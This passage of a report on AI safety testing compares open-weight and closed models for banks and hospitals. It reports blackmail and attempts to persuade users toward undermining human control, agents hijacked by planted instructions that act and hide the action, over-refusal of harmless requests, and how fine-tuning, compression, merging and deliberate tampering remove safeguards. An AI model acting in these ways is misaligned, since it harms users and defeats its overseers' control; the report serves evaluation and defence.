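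Open-weight developers can offer outsiders things that closed developers usually won't. The table compares an embedded assessor with a tester who only downloads the model. Some entries are inferences from how each arrangement works.

| | Embedded at a closed developer | Working from downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can test | Organisations the developer chooses | Anyone with the skills and hardware |
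| When testing can begin | Potentially before release | After release, unless the developer gives early access |
| Altering the model | Only as far as the agreement allows | Without technical limits |
| Training records and usage data | Whatever the agreement covers | Only what the developer publishes |
| Publishing results | Subject to redactions, and at OpenAI to requests for delay | No need for the developer's approval |
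| Repeating the test | Only for others with similar access | Anyone can, given the weights and test settings |

Government review may widen the gap in pre-release testing between open-weight and closed models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. The programme is secretive, so a bank may learn little from it even about closed models.

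### Could open developers test as deeply?

Some of the necessary testing is cheap. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning away a model's safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when the model resists thousands of training steps. A developer could surely afford to try that before release. A worst-case study like OpenAI's requires much more, including specialist tasks, reinforcement learning and people skilled at getting the most out of a model. OpenAI also had what it called a "field-leading" training stack, which a university or a small company can't match.

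Larger models are more expensive to test because fine-tuning requires considerably more memory than running a model. Testers then have to repeat the work for different attacks and settings. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* describes the proportionality framework of Mougan and colleagues, which includes development effort and disruption to infrastructure or deployment alongside computing costs.

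The required depth of testing can vary with the model. Tse and colleagues suggest the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, for open models that exceed the closed frontier, and simpler checks for those well below it. Simpler checks seem sensible for a small model that runs on a laptop. But it would be a mistake to use them for any model a few months behind the frontier, because the closed model that got there first may have filters and account checks around it. Tse and colleagues also say that open models should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones.

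**Incentives.** Publishing a worst-case study costs a developer money and may give critics an alarming result, and a model can attract millions of downloads without one. Firms that host the weights themselves may never pay the developer, so their demand for better evidence doesn't fund it. But a developer can't withdraw a dangerous model after release, which is a good reason to test for problems beforehand. Z.ai helped write the framework, which suggests that at least one major open developer sees some value in being known for such testing.

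Closed developers can also learn from their customers' conversations, as OpenAI did by replaying them through new models. An open developer that only publishes weights has no conversations to replay. Several of the largest open developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, also run hosted services and could try something similar, but their hosted traffic may look very different from a hospital's use of a model on its own servers.

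**Outside testing.** Supporters of open weights argue that the community makes up for much of this. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) says that releasing weights lets many researchers examine a model, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Government institutes already do some of this work at no charge to the developer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported testing open models on 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A full run could use 875 million tokens for one model, which few hospitals or small developers would pay for themselves.

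But outsiders choose the models and questions that interest them. They tend to study famous releases, while a bank may be using an obscure fine-tuned version of one. Tse and colleagues caution that openness improves safety only if people have the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

Delays in outside testing matter more for misuse risk than for deployment risk. If a test reveals a route to serious misuse a month after release, the developer can't recall the weights. A hospital may lose almost nothing from the same delay, because it can wait for the results before adopting the model. Free outside testing is therefore a reasonable substitute for some of the developer's work on deployment risk, but a poor one for worst-case testing before release.

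Developers could share the cost of tampering tests by paying for common tools, tasks and comparison results. Each developer now chooses its own attacks and comparison models, so the results are hard to compare. A shared test run by one outside group would also make it harder for a developer to choose only the attacks its model withstands. To help prevent misuse, the group would need access to the model before release, as Z.ai's security partners had.

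Tests of open models are easier to reproduce than tests of closed ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that evaluators can lock a test to an exact checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and publish a protocol that others can repeat. A bank that doubts a published failure rate can rerun the test on the same weights.

### Tests for ordinary failures

A hospital would learn very little about its discharge-letter tool from most of this testing. OpenAI limited METR's recommendations to catastrophic risk. Meta tested hacking, chemistry and biology, and took only a preliminary look at the model's undesirable tendencies. The model showed these at rates similar to most of the open models, while gpt-oss-120b was among those with substantially lower rates. This comparison can help someone choose between models, but it doesn't measure how often either one omits an allergy from a summary.

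Tse and colleagues include accidents in their framework and warn that a flaw in one popular base model can spread to everything built on it. If fifty hospitals use the same weights, their tools may all misread the same kind of letter. Each hospital would see a few isolated errors, and the developer might see none.

Closed-model developers' deeper testing also mostly covers catastrophic risks, so it gives a regulated firm less of an advantage than it may seem. A bank that uses a thoroughly tested closed model still has to check whether the model correctly explains why the bank refused a loan.

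Developers can't reasonably test their models on every bank's products or every hospital's letters. But they could help by publishing how often the model leaves facts out of long documents, how much its answers vary between runs, and how its results change at the lower precisions that firms commonly use. These tests don't require weapons experts or reinforcement learning environments. Developers should report the number of test cases and the settings along with each score.

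The computing for such tests can be very cheap. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, a 2026 oncology study, tested nine models on cancer treatment decisions. The whole evaluation cost $2.07 in API fees for GLM-5 and $3.73 for GLM-5.1, both open-weight models. Those figures don't include the experts' time, and a hospital would probably spend far more on staff to check the answers than on running the model.

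Hospitals could divide that work by building a shared set of letters with the correct allergies marked, after removing anything that identifies patients. An outside group could keep the set private, so that developers couldn't train on it, and publish the results for each exact version of a model. A hospital considering those versions could then rule out the worst without testing them. It would still need to test the rest on its own letters, with its own prompts and settings, before letting clerks use them.

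## What have independent tests found in open models as released?

Since late 2025, outside testers have published more results on whether open-weight models will help with hacking or weapons than on the everyday failures that worry a bank or hospital. Closed models do better on most of these tests, but the gap between developers is often larger than the gap between open and closed models.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while safeguard tests measure whether it refuses requests or resists manipulation when it should. News coverage often mixes the two, although a model can improve on one and not the other. All the results here are for models as released, so they don't show what someone could do by altering the weights.

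### Harmful requests

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The American group included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, so the evaluation compared models by country more than by whether they were open or closed.

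A newer DeepSeek model was just as weak under attack. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own API. The model refused every direct request for help with mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but under three kinds of attack it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every area. The attacks took 15 minutes to two and a half hours of effort. One was a publicly known attack on an earlier DeepSeek model that still worked unchanged.

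A fixed list of test prompts can miss this kind of weakness. When Agarwal ran one on four models in August 2026, V4 Pro scored best, at 0.032 on a scale where 0 means no harmful help. GPT-4o scored 0.053 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.203. A buyer who saw only those scores might have chosen V4 Pro as the hardest to misuse.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is closer to what a self-hosting firm needs. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and added no filters. It tested the closed models with the filters their customers get. The comparison is fair for a firm choosing between these two arrangements, but it doesn't reliably show which developer trained its model better.

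GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious hacking requests, and public jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. It refused none of ten longer tasks that required developing a working exploit for a software flaw.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also saw no refusals when it tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

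The wording of the tasks probably explains why GLM-5.2 refused most requests in one test and none in others. CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose, while the other tests asked the model to develop exploits, which a bank's own security team might also do. After a break-in at Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 because hosted models had blocked its defensive work. A refusal rate of zero on such tasks increases the risk of misuse, but some buyers will want a model that does not refuse them.

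Closed models can also have weak safeguards. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many requests) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### One set of weights on two services

Most published tests use whatever hosting is convenient. Agarwal's single-author audit of Kimi K3 is more relevant to self-hosting because it compares Moonshot's filtered service with the official weights on unfiltered servers run by Together, a third-party host.

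| Behaviour of Kimi K3 | Moonshot's service | Official weights hosted by Together |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22% to 26%, depending on the grading method |
| Honesty score when the prompt gave a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade a user towards undermining human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refusal of unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |

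The blackmail figures come from 100 runs in each arrangement, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But Agarwal also left written reasoning on in Moonshot's service and turned it off on Together's, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the filter. A bank that self-hosts Kimi K3 with reasoning on would be using a configuration the audit didn't test. Kimi K3 also nearly always identified the situation as a test.

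The refusal figures are the most striking for ordinary use. Agarwal attributes the 70% refusal rate to Moonshot's filter, which returned empty replies to most of the harmless prompts. The same weights seemed well calibrated without the filter. The audit's appendix gives different refusal figures for Kimi K3 without explaining why, so someone should repeat the refusal tests before a bank relies on them. Agarwal's published logs make that easier.

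### What the capability tests add

Capability results matter to a regulated firm even if it never adopts the model, because they indicate what attackers will soon be able to use against the firm.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but did less well on longer simulated attacks. The institute's evaluations were "largely unimpeded by safeguards", although V4 Pro occasionally refused.

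Kimi K3 improved on this within weeks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, just before the planned release of the weights. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target (the ability to run any code on it), while the strongest closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

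The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. It got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run bank. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions.

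The testers disabled the closed models' outer safeguards in these tests to measure the most each model could do. A customer of a closed service would therefore get less help with an attack than the scores suggest, while someone running Kimi K3 would get the full amount.

Outside tests can also correct a developer's claims about general ability. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro matched closed models about two months old. CAISI tested it in April 2026 on a set of benchmarks fixed in advance, some of them unpublished, and estimated the lag at about eight months. V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known public science test, against 96% for GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern in July, which supports the usual advice to test on cases the developer can't have seen.

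Test results don't always arrive in time to be useful. A former US official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The Kimi K3 assessment took one week from the model's launch, so the delay isn't inevitable.

### Planted instructions in documents

A fraudster could send a bank an invoice containing an instruction to change a supplier's account number. When a clerk asks the bank's AI assistant to process the invoice, the assistant may follow that instruction too. Researchers call this agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. It is one of the more serious risks for a firm whose assistant reads outside documents and can act on them, because it can happen even when every employee involved is honest.

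In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

GLM-5.2 did far better in July 2026. CAISI tried 31 public attacks, planted in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than the other open models but fewer than the American closed ones. That part of the test covered only one malicious goal and one kind of planted text, so the ranking is tentative. But it does show that resisting published attacks doesn't prove a model can resist new ones.

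The largest set of results comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with government institutes and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios included work in healthcare and finance. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it in its reply to the user.

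Every model tested failed against some attacks. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on the open-weight Kimi K2, compared with 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models.

The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, including two that had not been in the competition. The models without image support faced slightly fewer attacks.

| Model | Weights | Share of rerun attacks that succeeded |
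|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | Open | 30% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | Open | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |

These percentages are high because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model. Dziemian and colleagues found open models more vulnerable in general, but a bank that switched from Kimi K2 to Nova 1 Premier for security would have become more vulnerable to these attacks. The difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro suggests that a developer can make its models much more resistant in one generation.

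Real attackers would usually know less than the participants, who could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. But an assistant that reads thousands of outside documents a day gives an attacker many chances. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that robustness did not consistently follow capability, so a firm can't assume that the most capable model is safe. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, so these figures describe an older generation of models.

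OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, did poorly in another test of agents. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that 70.0% of direct attacks and 32.8% of indirect attacks on it succeeded. Every closed model in the study was substantially safer. gpt-oss-120b usually recognised requests for openly malicious code, but it often complied with instructions that presented stealing credentials or weakening permissions as normal work. At a bank, an instruction to weaken permissions could easily pass for routine IT work.

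### Invented facts, personal data and unequal treatment

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) put 121 models through 46 tests, which cover many of the failures that a bank or hospital would meet in normal use. It tested the open models on local servers and the closed ones through APIs with the providers' filters on.

The paper's model names are misleading. Its "GPT-5" is the smaller GPT-5 mini, its "Claude-4.5" is Haiku, and its "Gemini 3" is Flash. It also lists DeepSeek-R1 as proprietary, though the weights are public. The table below shows selected results under the fuller names. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

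| Model | Weights | Avoiding invented facts | Protecting personal data | Fairness | Answering harmless requests | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 83.9 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 87.9 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 82.7 | 65.1 | 76.7 | 94.4 | 70.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 80.8 | 78.7 | 62.7 | 82.3 | 98.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 75.7 | 69.6 | 79.0 | 85.3 | 73.6 |
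| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 74.9 | 84.7 | 61.6 | 91.5 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 72.1 | 74.4 | 58.9 | 94.0 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Open | 71.5 | 48.4 | 71.2 | 79.6 | 99.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 64.2 | 76.9 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 91.9 |

The closed models are better at avoiding invented facts, and this is probably the result that should worry a hospital most. gpt-oss-120b scores almost 20 points below GPT-5 mini. But the score combines general-knowledge questions with tests of whether an answer is faithful to a supplied document. A tool that summarises discharge letters depends mainly on this faithfulness, so the hospital should look at the results of those tests separately.

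The personal-data score reflects whether a model reproduces names and email addresses from its training data, and whether it recognises that it shouldn't disclose things like bank details. Qwen3.5-27B is the best of these models at resisting jailbreaks and the worst at protecting personal data. Across all the models, Deniz and colleagues found that privacy was only weakly related to most other kinds of safety, so a bank can't infer how well a model protects personal data from how well it resists jailbreaks. The bank also has to test for itself whether an assistant connected to its customer database would show one customer's records to another.

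Newer models often did worse on privacy. Deniz and colleagues found that privacy scores fell from one generation to the next in five of seven model families. The largest drop was 21.7 points, between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Part of that drop may come from comparing a full-size model with a smaller one, since the "GPT-5" they tested is the mini version.

Gemma 4 31B, an open model, has the highest fairness score. The tests measure stereotypes in reasoning, differences in the income or occupation that a model predicts for people of different race, sex or age, and favouritism towards particular ideologies. These tasks are quite different from lending decisions, so a lender would need to test its own system with matched applications that differ only in the applicant's protected characteristics.

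gpt-oss-120b shows how much the type of test matters. It scored 91.9 for resisting jailbreaks in conversation, yet seven in ten direct attacks succeeded when *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* tested it as an agent. A bank that gives a model tools should give more weight to tests with tools.

### Refusing legitimate requests

A model can score well on safety by refusing too much. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest in aiXamine for declining harmful requests, at 99.3, but it also refused about one in three harmless ones. Deniz and colleagues found a moderate trade-off across models between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions.

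Llama 3.3 70B refuses little and is easy to jailbreak, while gpt-oss-120b has the lowest score in the table above for answering harmless requests. For an anti-fraud team or a toxicology ward, gpt-oss-120b's caution could be a bigger nuisance than Llama's permissiveness. Either could check this in an afternoon by running a few hundred of its own past questions through the model.

### Political slant

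In CAISI's 2025 comparison, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did, according to NIST.

A model's answers can vary greatly with the language of the question. CAISI found in November 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% when asked in English, and very few when asked in Spanish or Arabic. A bank that serves customers in Chinese could miss this behavior if it tested the model only in English.

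CAISI is independent of the developers but not neutral in every sense. NIST's announcement of the 2025 results quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". The tests also check for slant in only one direction, so they can't show whether an American model leans some other way. Undetected slant is a minor risk for most banking and hospital work, but it may matter to a public body that answers citizens' questions.

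### Health and finance

The clearest published comparison of open and closed models in a health setting tests them at controlling robots that attend to patients, a use few hospitals have adopted yet. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models control of a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

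The median closed model broke them in 23.7% of cases and the median open model in 72.8%. Claude models averaged 13.5%, Gemini 28.0% and GPT 36.9%, while Llama models averaged 80.7%. Most models refused openly destructive instructions more often than plausible ones, such as adjusting the settings on a life-support machine.

Some of this very large gap comes from which models were tested. The 46 open models included some with under a billion parameters, 14 versions specialised for medicine, and several models from 2024. Older models did worse in both the open and closed groups. A hospital considering a large open model from 2026 should expect better than 72.8%, though newer closed models were still ahead of open models released at about the same time.

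Nakao and Takemoto also gave the models harmless versions of the same instructions. On average, the models refused 11.9% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 46.3%, so some of the models that were safest with harmful instructions would also have been frustrating to use. Across all the models, however, the violation rate was unrelated to the rate of refusing harmless instructions, so low violation rates did not generally come from refusing everything.

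Studies of ordinary medical answers rarely separate open models from closed ones. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a test of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that found potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and a physician-led study in which 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions were unsafe. It also cites a study in which AI judges showed almost no agreement with one another on absolute scores. A hospital comparing two medical benchmarks should check who graded the answers before relying on a difference of a few points.

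Testers in finance have concentrated on whether models know the subject. *FinSafetyBench* (2026) describes safety as "significantly underexplored" by comparison and offers a benchmark that tests models with jailbreaks in financial scenarios. *FinGuard* (2026) points out that existing financial safety tests give an overall rating without identifying the type of violation. A bank's compliance officer couldn't tell from an overall rating whether a model failed by helping to launder money or by leaving a required disclosure out of a loan refusal. A jailbreak test would probably miss the omitted disclosure, because that failure happens in ordinary use.

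### How much does openness explain?

aiXamine's results allow a rough calculation. Of the 20 models with the highest overall scores, 12 are open-weight and eight are closed. The closed models average 75.7 for avoiding invented facts and the open ones 69.4. On personal data the averages are 73.6 and 66.1. The open models are ahead on fairness, at 67.6 to 64.9, and on resisting jailbreaks, at 81.4 to 72.5.

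Five of those 12 open models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and excluding them reverses two of the comparisons with closed models. The open average for personal data rises to 76.1, which is better than the closed models, and the open average for jailbreaks falls to 68.9, which is worse. The gap on invented facts widens slightly, so it looks more like a real weakness of the open models in this group.

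Two open models differed even more in Agarwal's audit. In the blackmail scenario, DeepSeek V4 Pro misbehaved in 98% of runs and Kimi K3 in at most 26%. Among the closed models, GPT-4o misbehaved in 13% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

Differences between developers may, however, reflect the size and age of their models. When Nakao and Takemoto analysed the open models by size and release date, larger and newer ones were safer, and model family explained almost nothing more. They had only four families, so they treat this as suggestive. If it holds up, some of the poor reputation of Llama models would come from their age and size, and a firm that picks a small open model to save on hardware may be giving up more safety than it realises.

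Openness makes the most difference to the protection around the model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without filters and the closed models with theirs, because that is how a self-hosting firm and an API customer would use them. Some of the closed models' advantage on harmful requests therefore comes from the filters in the service, and a firm could try to add similar protection to an open model.

The ranking also depends on what the firm cares about. Deniz and colleagues rescored 15 leading models with extra weight on invented facts, privacy and safety, as a hospital might. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first with 81.6. Gemma 4 31B was the best open model, in fifth place with 79.3. Qwen3.5-27B fell to last place from ninth, its rank when every category counted equally.

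## What happens to safeguards when a model is fine-tuned, compressed or altered?

Few firms run an open model exactly as its developer released it. A bank may fine-tune it on its own correspondence, and a hospital may compress it to fit a cheaper GPU. Either change can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. How much this matters depends on the product. A tool that summarises discharge letters for clerks rarely has to refuse anything, while a chatbot on a bank's public website probably has to refuse requests every day.

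### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that a chat model could start answering harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples. They suggested that the model might be forgetting what it had learned about harm, or that training it to be helpful might make it less cautious. Other researchers then studied which data caused the problem. A 2024 paper by He and colleagues pointed to harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, and Eiras and colleagues found in 2025 that the effect depended on whether the data were general instructions or narrow tasks.

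In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning affected refusal in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They made most of these with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, their correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Each fine-tuning run used 1,600 examples. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests and had a language model judge whether each response complied.

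| Model | Complied before fine-tuning | After general or coding instructions | After school maths or medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34% to 59% | 0.3% to 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23% to 34% | 1.4% to 3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46% to 92% | 22% to 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13% to 22% | 0.3% to 1.0% |

Training all of Llama's weights on the instruction data raised its compliance even further, to between 54% and 84%. The narrow tasks mostly had little effect on refusals, but the maths questions raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on the same maths data, which caused no such loss in Cao and colleagues' runs. The training settings may explain the difference, but a bank still can't assume that a narrow task is harmless.

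Two fine-tuning runs can turn out differently even with the same model and data. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run and changed only the random seed, compliance differed by up to 26 points. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that the damage to safeguards sometimes levels off after as few as 100 examples, so keeping the training set small offers little protection.

Fine-tuning seems to weaken safeguards by changing how answers begin. In 2025, Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects an answer's first few words. Ordinary fine-tuning examples contain no refusals, so the model learns from each one to start by helping, and it can carry this habit over to requests it should refuse.

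Cao and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had made models forget what counts as harmful. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then used it unchanged on the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. At the last position before the answer, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

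A probe could still separate harmful from harmless requests using the fine-tuned models' activations, but the models refused fewer of the harmful ones. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the shrinkage caused the drop in refusals. A firm that hosts its own model can read its activations, so a monitor built on such a probe might keep working after fine-tuning. The probe was less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources, which is a drawback for a public chatbot.

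Training on medical exam questions did little harm to safety in that study, but finished medical models have often been less safe than the models they were built from. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested models in Japanese medical conversations and compared two medical models with their Qwen3 base models. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion one. Nakao and Takemoto tested how safely medical models and their base models controlled a hospital robot. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Perhaps finished models do worse because the data used to train a medical assistant are more like general instructions than exam questions.

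*TRIDENT* (2025) tested 19 models against professional codes of ethics for doctors, lawyers and investment analysts. Strong general models could meet basic expectations, but specialised ones often failed. A hospital should therefore not treat "medical" in a model's name as evidence of safety.

### Compressing the weights

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits allow only sixteen values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is rounded to 0.2. The file shrinks to about a quarter of its usual size, and the model usually stays nearly as capable.

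After altering a model, firms often check only that it is still capable, which can miss a loss of safeguards. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this approach on six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Of 11 versions compressed to 4 bits with two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ, seven had refusal rates for harmful requests that fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while their quality scores held steady or rose. The largest drop was in a version of Llama-3.2-1B whose quality score rose by 8 points.

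Other formats did better. With the popular llama.cpp software, none of the 5-bit, 6-bit or 8-bit versions changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points, and neither did the usual 4-bit format, Q4_K_M. However, one of the six models failed Kadadekar's overall safety check in Q4_K_M.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits, but the 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. But in a different test, which forced the first few words of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

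Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise of equal size, produced almost no average change in behaviour. Scaling the real errors up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding, which differs from one build to the next, so a bank can't rely on somebody else's test of "the 4-bit version" unless it runs the same file that was tested.

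Server software may also compress the key-value cache, the working memory that a model keeps of the conversation so far. This leaves the weights untouched, so a deployer may not think of it as changing the model. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found little change in refusal rates at 8 or 4 bits, but a sharp drop at 2. Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of harmful requests with a full-precision cache, 73.1% at 4 bits and 13.4% at 2. DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate had already fallen from 51.9% to 32.8% at 3 bits.

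### Pruning and merging

Pruning makes a model smaller or faster by setting some of its weights to zero. Light pruning seems fairly safe. In baseline tests, *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) measured a jailbreak success rate on Qwen2.5-7B of 7.7% before pruning and 9.0% after one method removed a fifth of the weights. When the same method removed half, the rate was 17% or 25%, depending on the pattern of removal.

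A cruder method that also removed half the weights cut the jailbreak rate to 5.7%, but the model then solved none of the maths or programming problems. A model can appear safe because it no longer works properly, so a safety test should come with a test of ability. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, in models that also process images, safety fell sharply as pruning rose from 30% to 50%. Quantising those models to 4 bits preserved refusals better than pruning did.

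Merging combines models without training. In the simplest method, a firm subtracts a base model's weights from those of a specialist built on it, then adds a fraction of the difference to the base or to another model built on it. Hammoud and colleagues (2024) showed that careless merging can weaken safety. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merged models from three base models, adding either a harmless maths specialist or a model without safeguards.

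On a fixed list of 400 harmful requests, the original Qwen2.5-7B complied with 20% and Llama-3.1-8B with 17%. Merging in a maths model did not raise either figure, but merging in a model without safeguards raised them to as much as 61% and 54%, respectively. Mistral-7B started at 48%, and both merges raised its rate, so a base model with weak safety training may become less safe after any merge.

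The fixed list also did not reveal a large difference between Qwen and Llama. Both maths merges refused nearly everything on it, but six public jailbreak templates, tried on each request, succeeded against the Qwen merges 66% to 76% of the time and the Llama merges 22% to 24%. Another attack worked well on the original Qwen too, so the merges had probably inherited the weakness.

### Removing safeguards on purpose

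People who want a model without safeguards can make one or download one. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how harmful 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters could become when altered. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained to resist such changes. The team applied nine kinds of alteration, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attacks, and tried up to 40 settings for each. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. This limit matters because an attacker has little use for a ruined model.

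The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether an answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack, and ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, so size evidently does not protect a model. These results cover only refusals, and a model can comply with a dangerous request without knowing the right answer.

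*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) takes knowledge into account by multiplying a model's accuracy on harmless questions related to biological weapons by the share of openly dangerous biology requests it complies with. The safety gap is the difference in this product before and after the model's safeguards are removed. In the Llama-3 family, accuracy rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Most of the original models complied with under 5% of the dangerous requests, while altered models complied with up to 95%.

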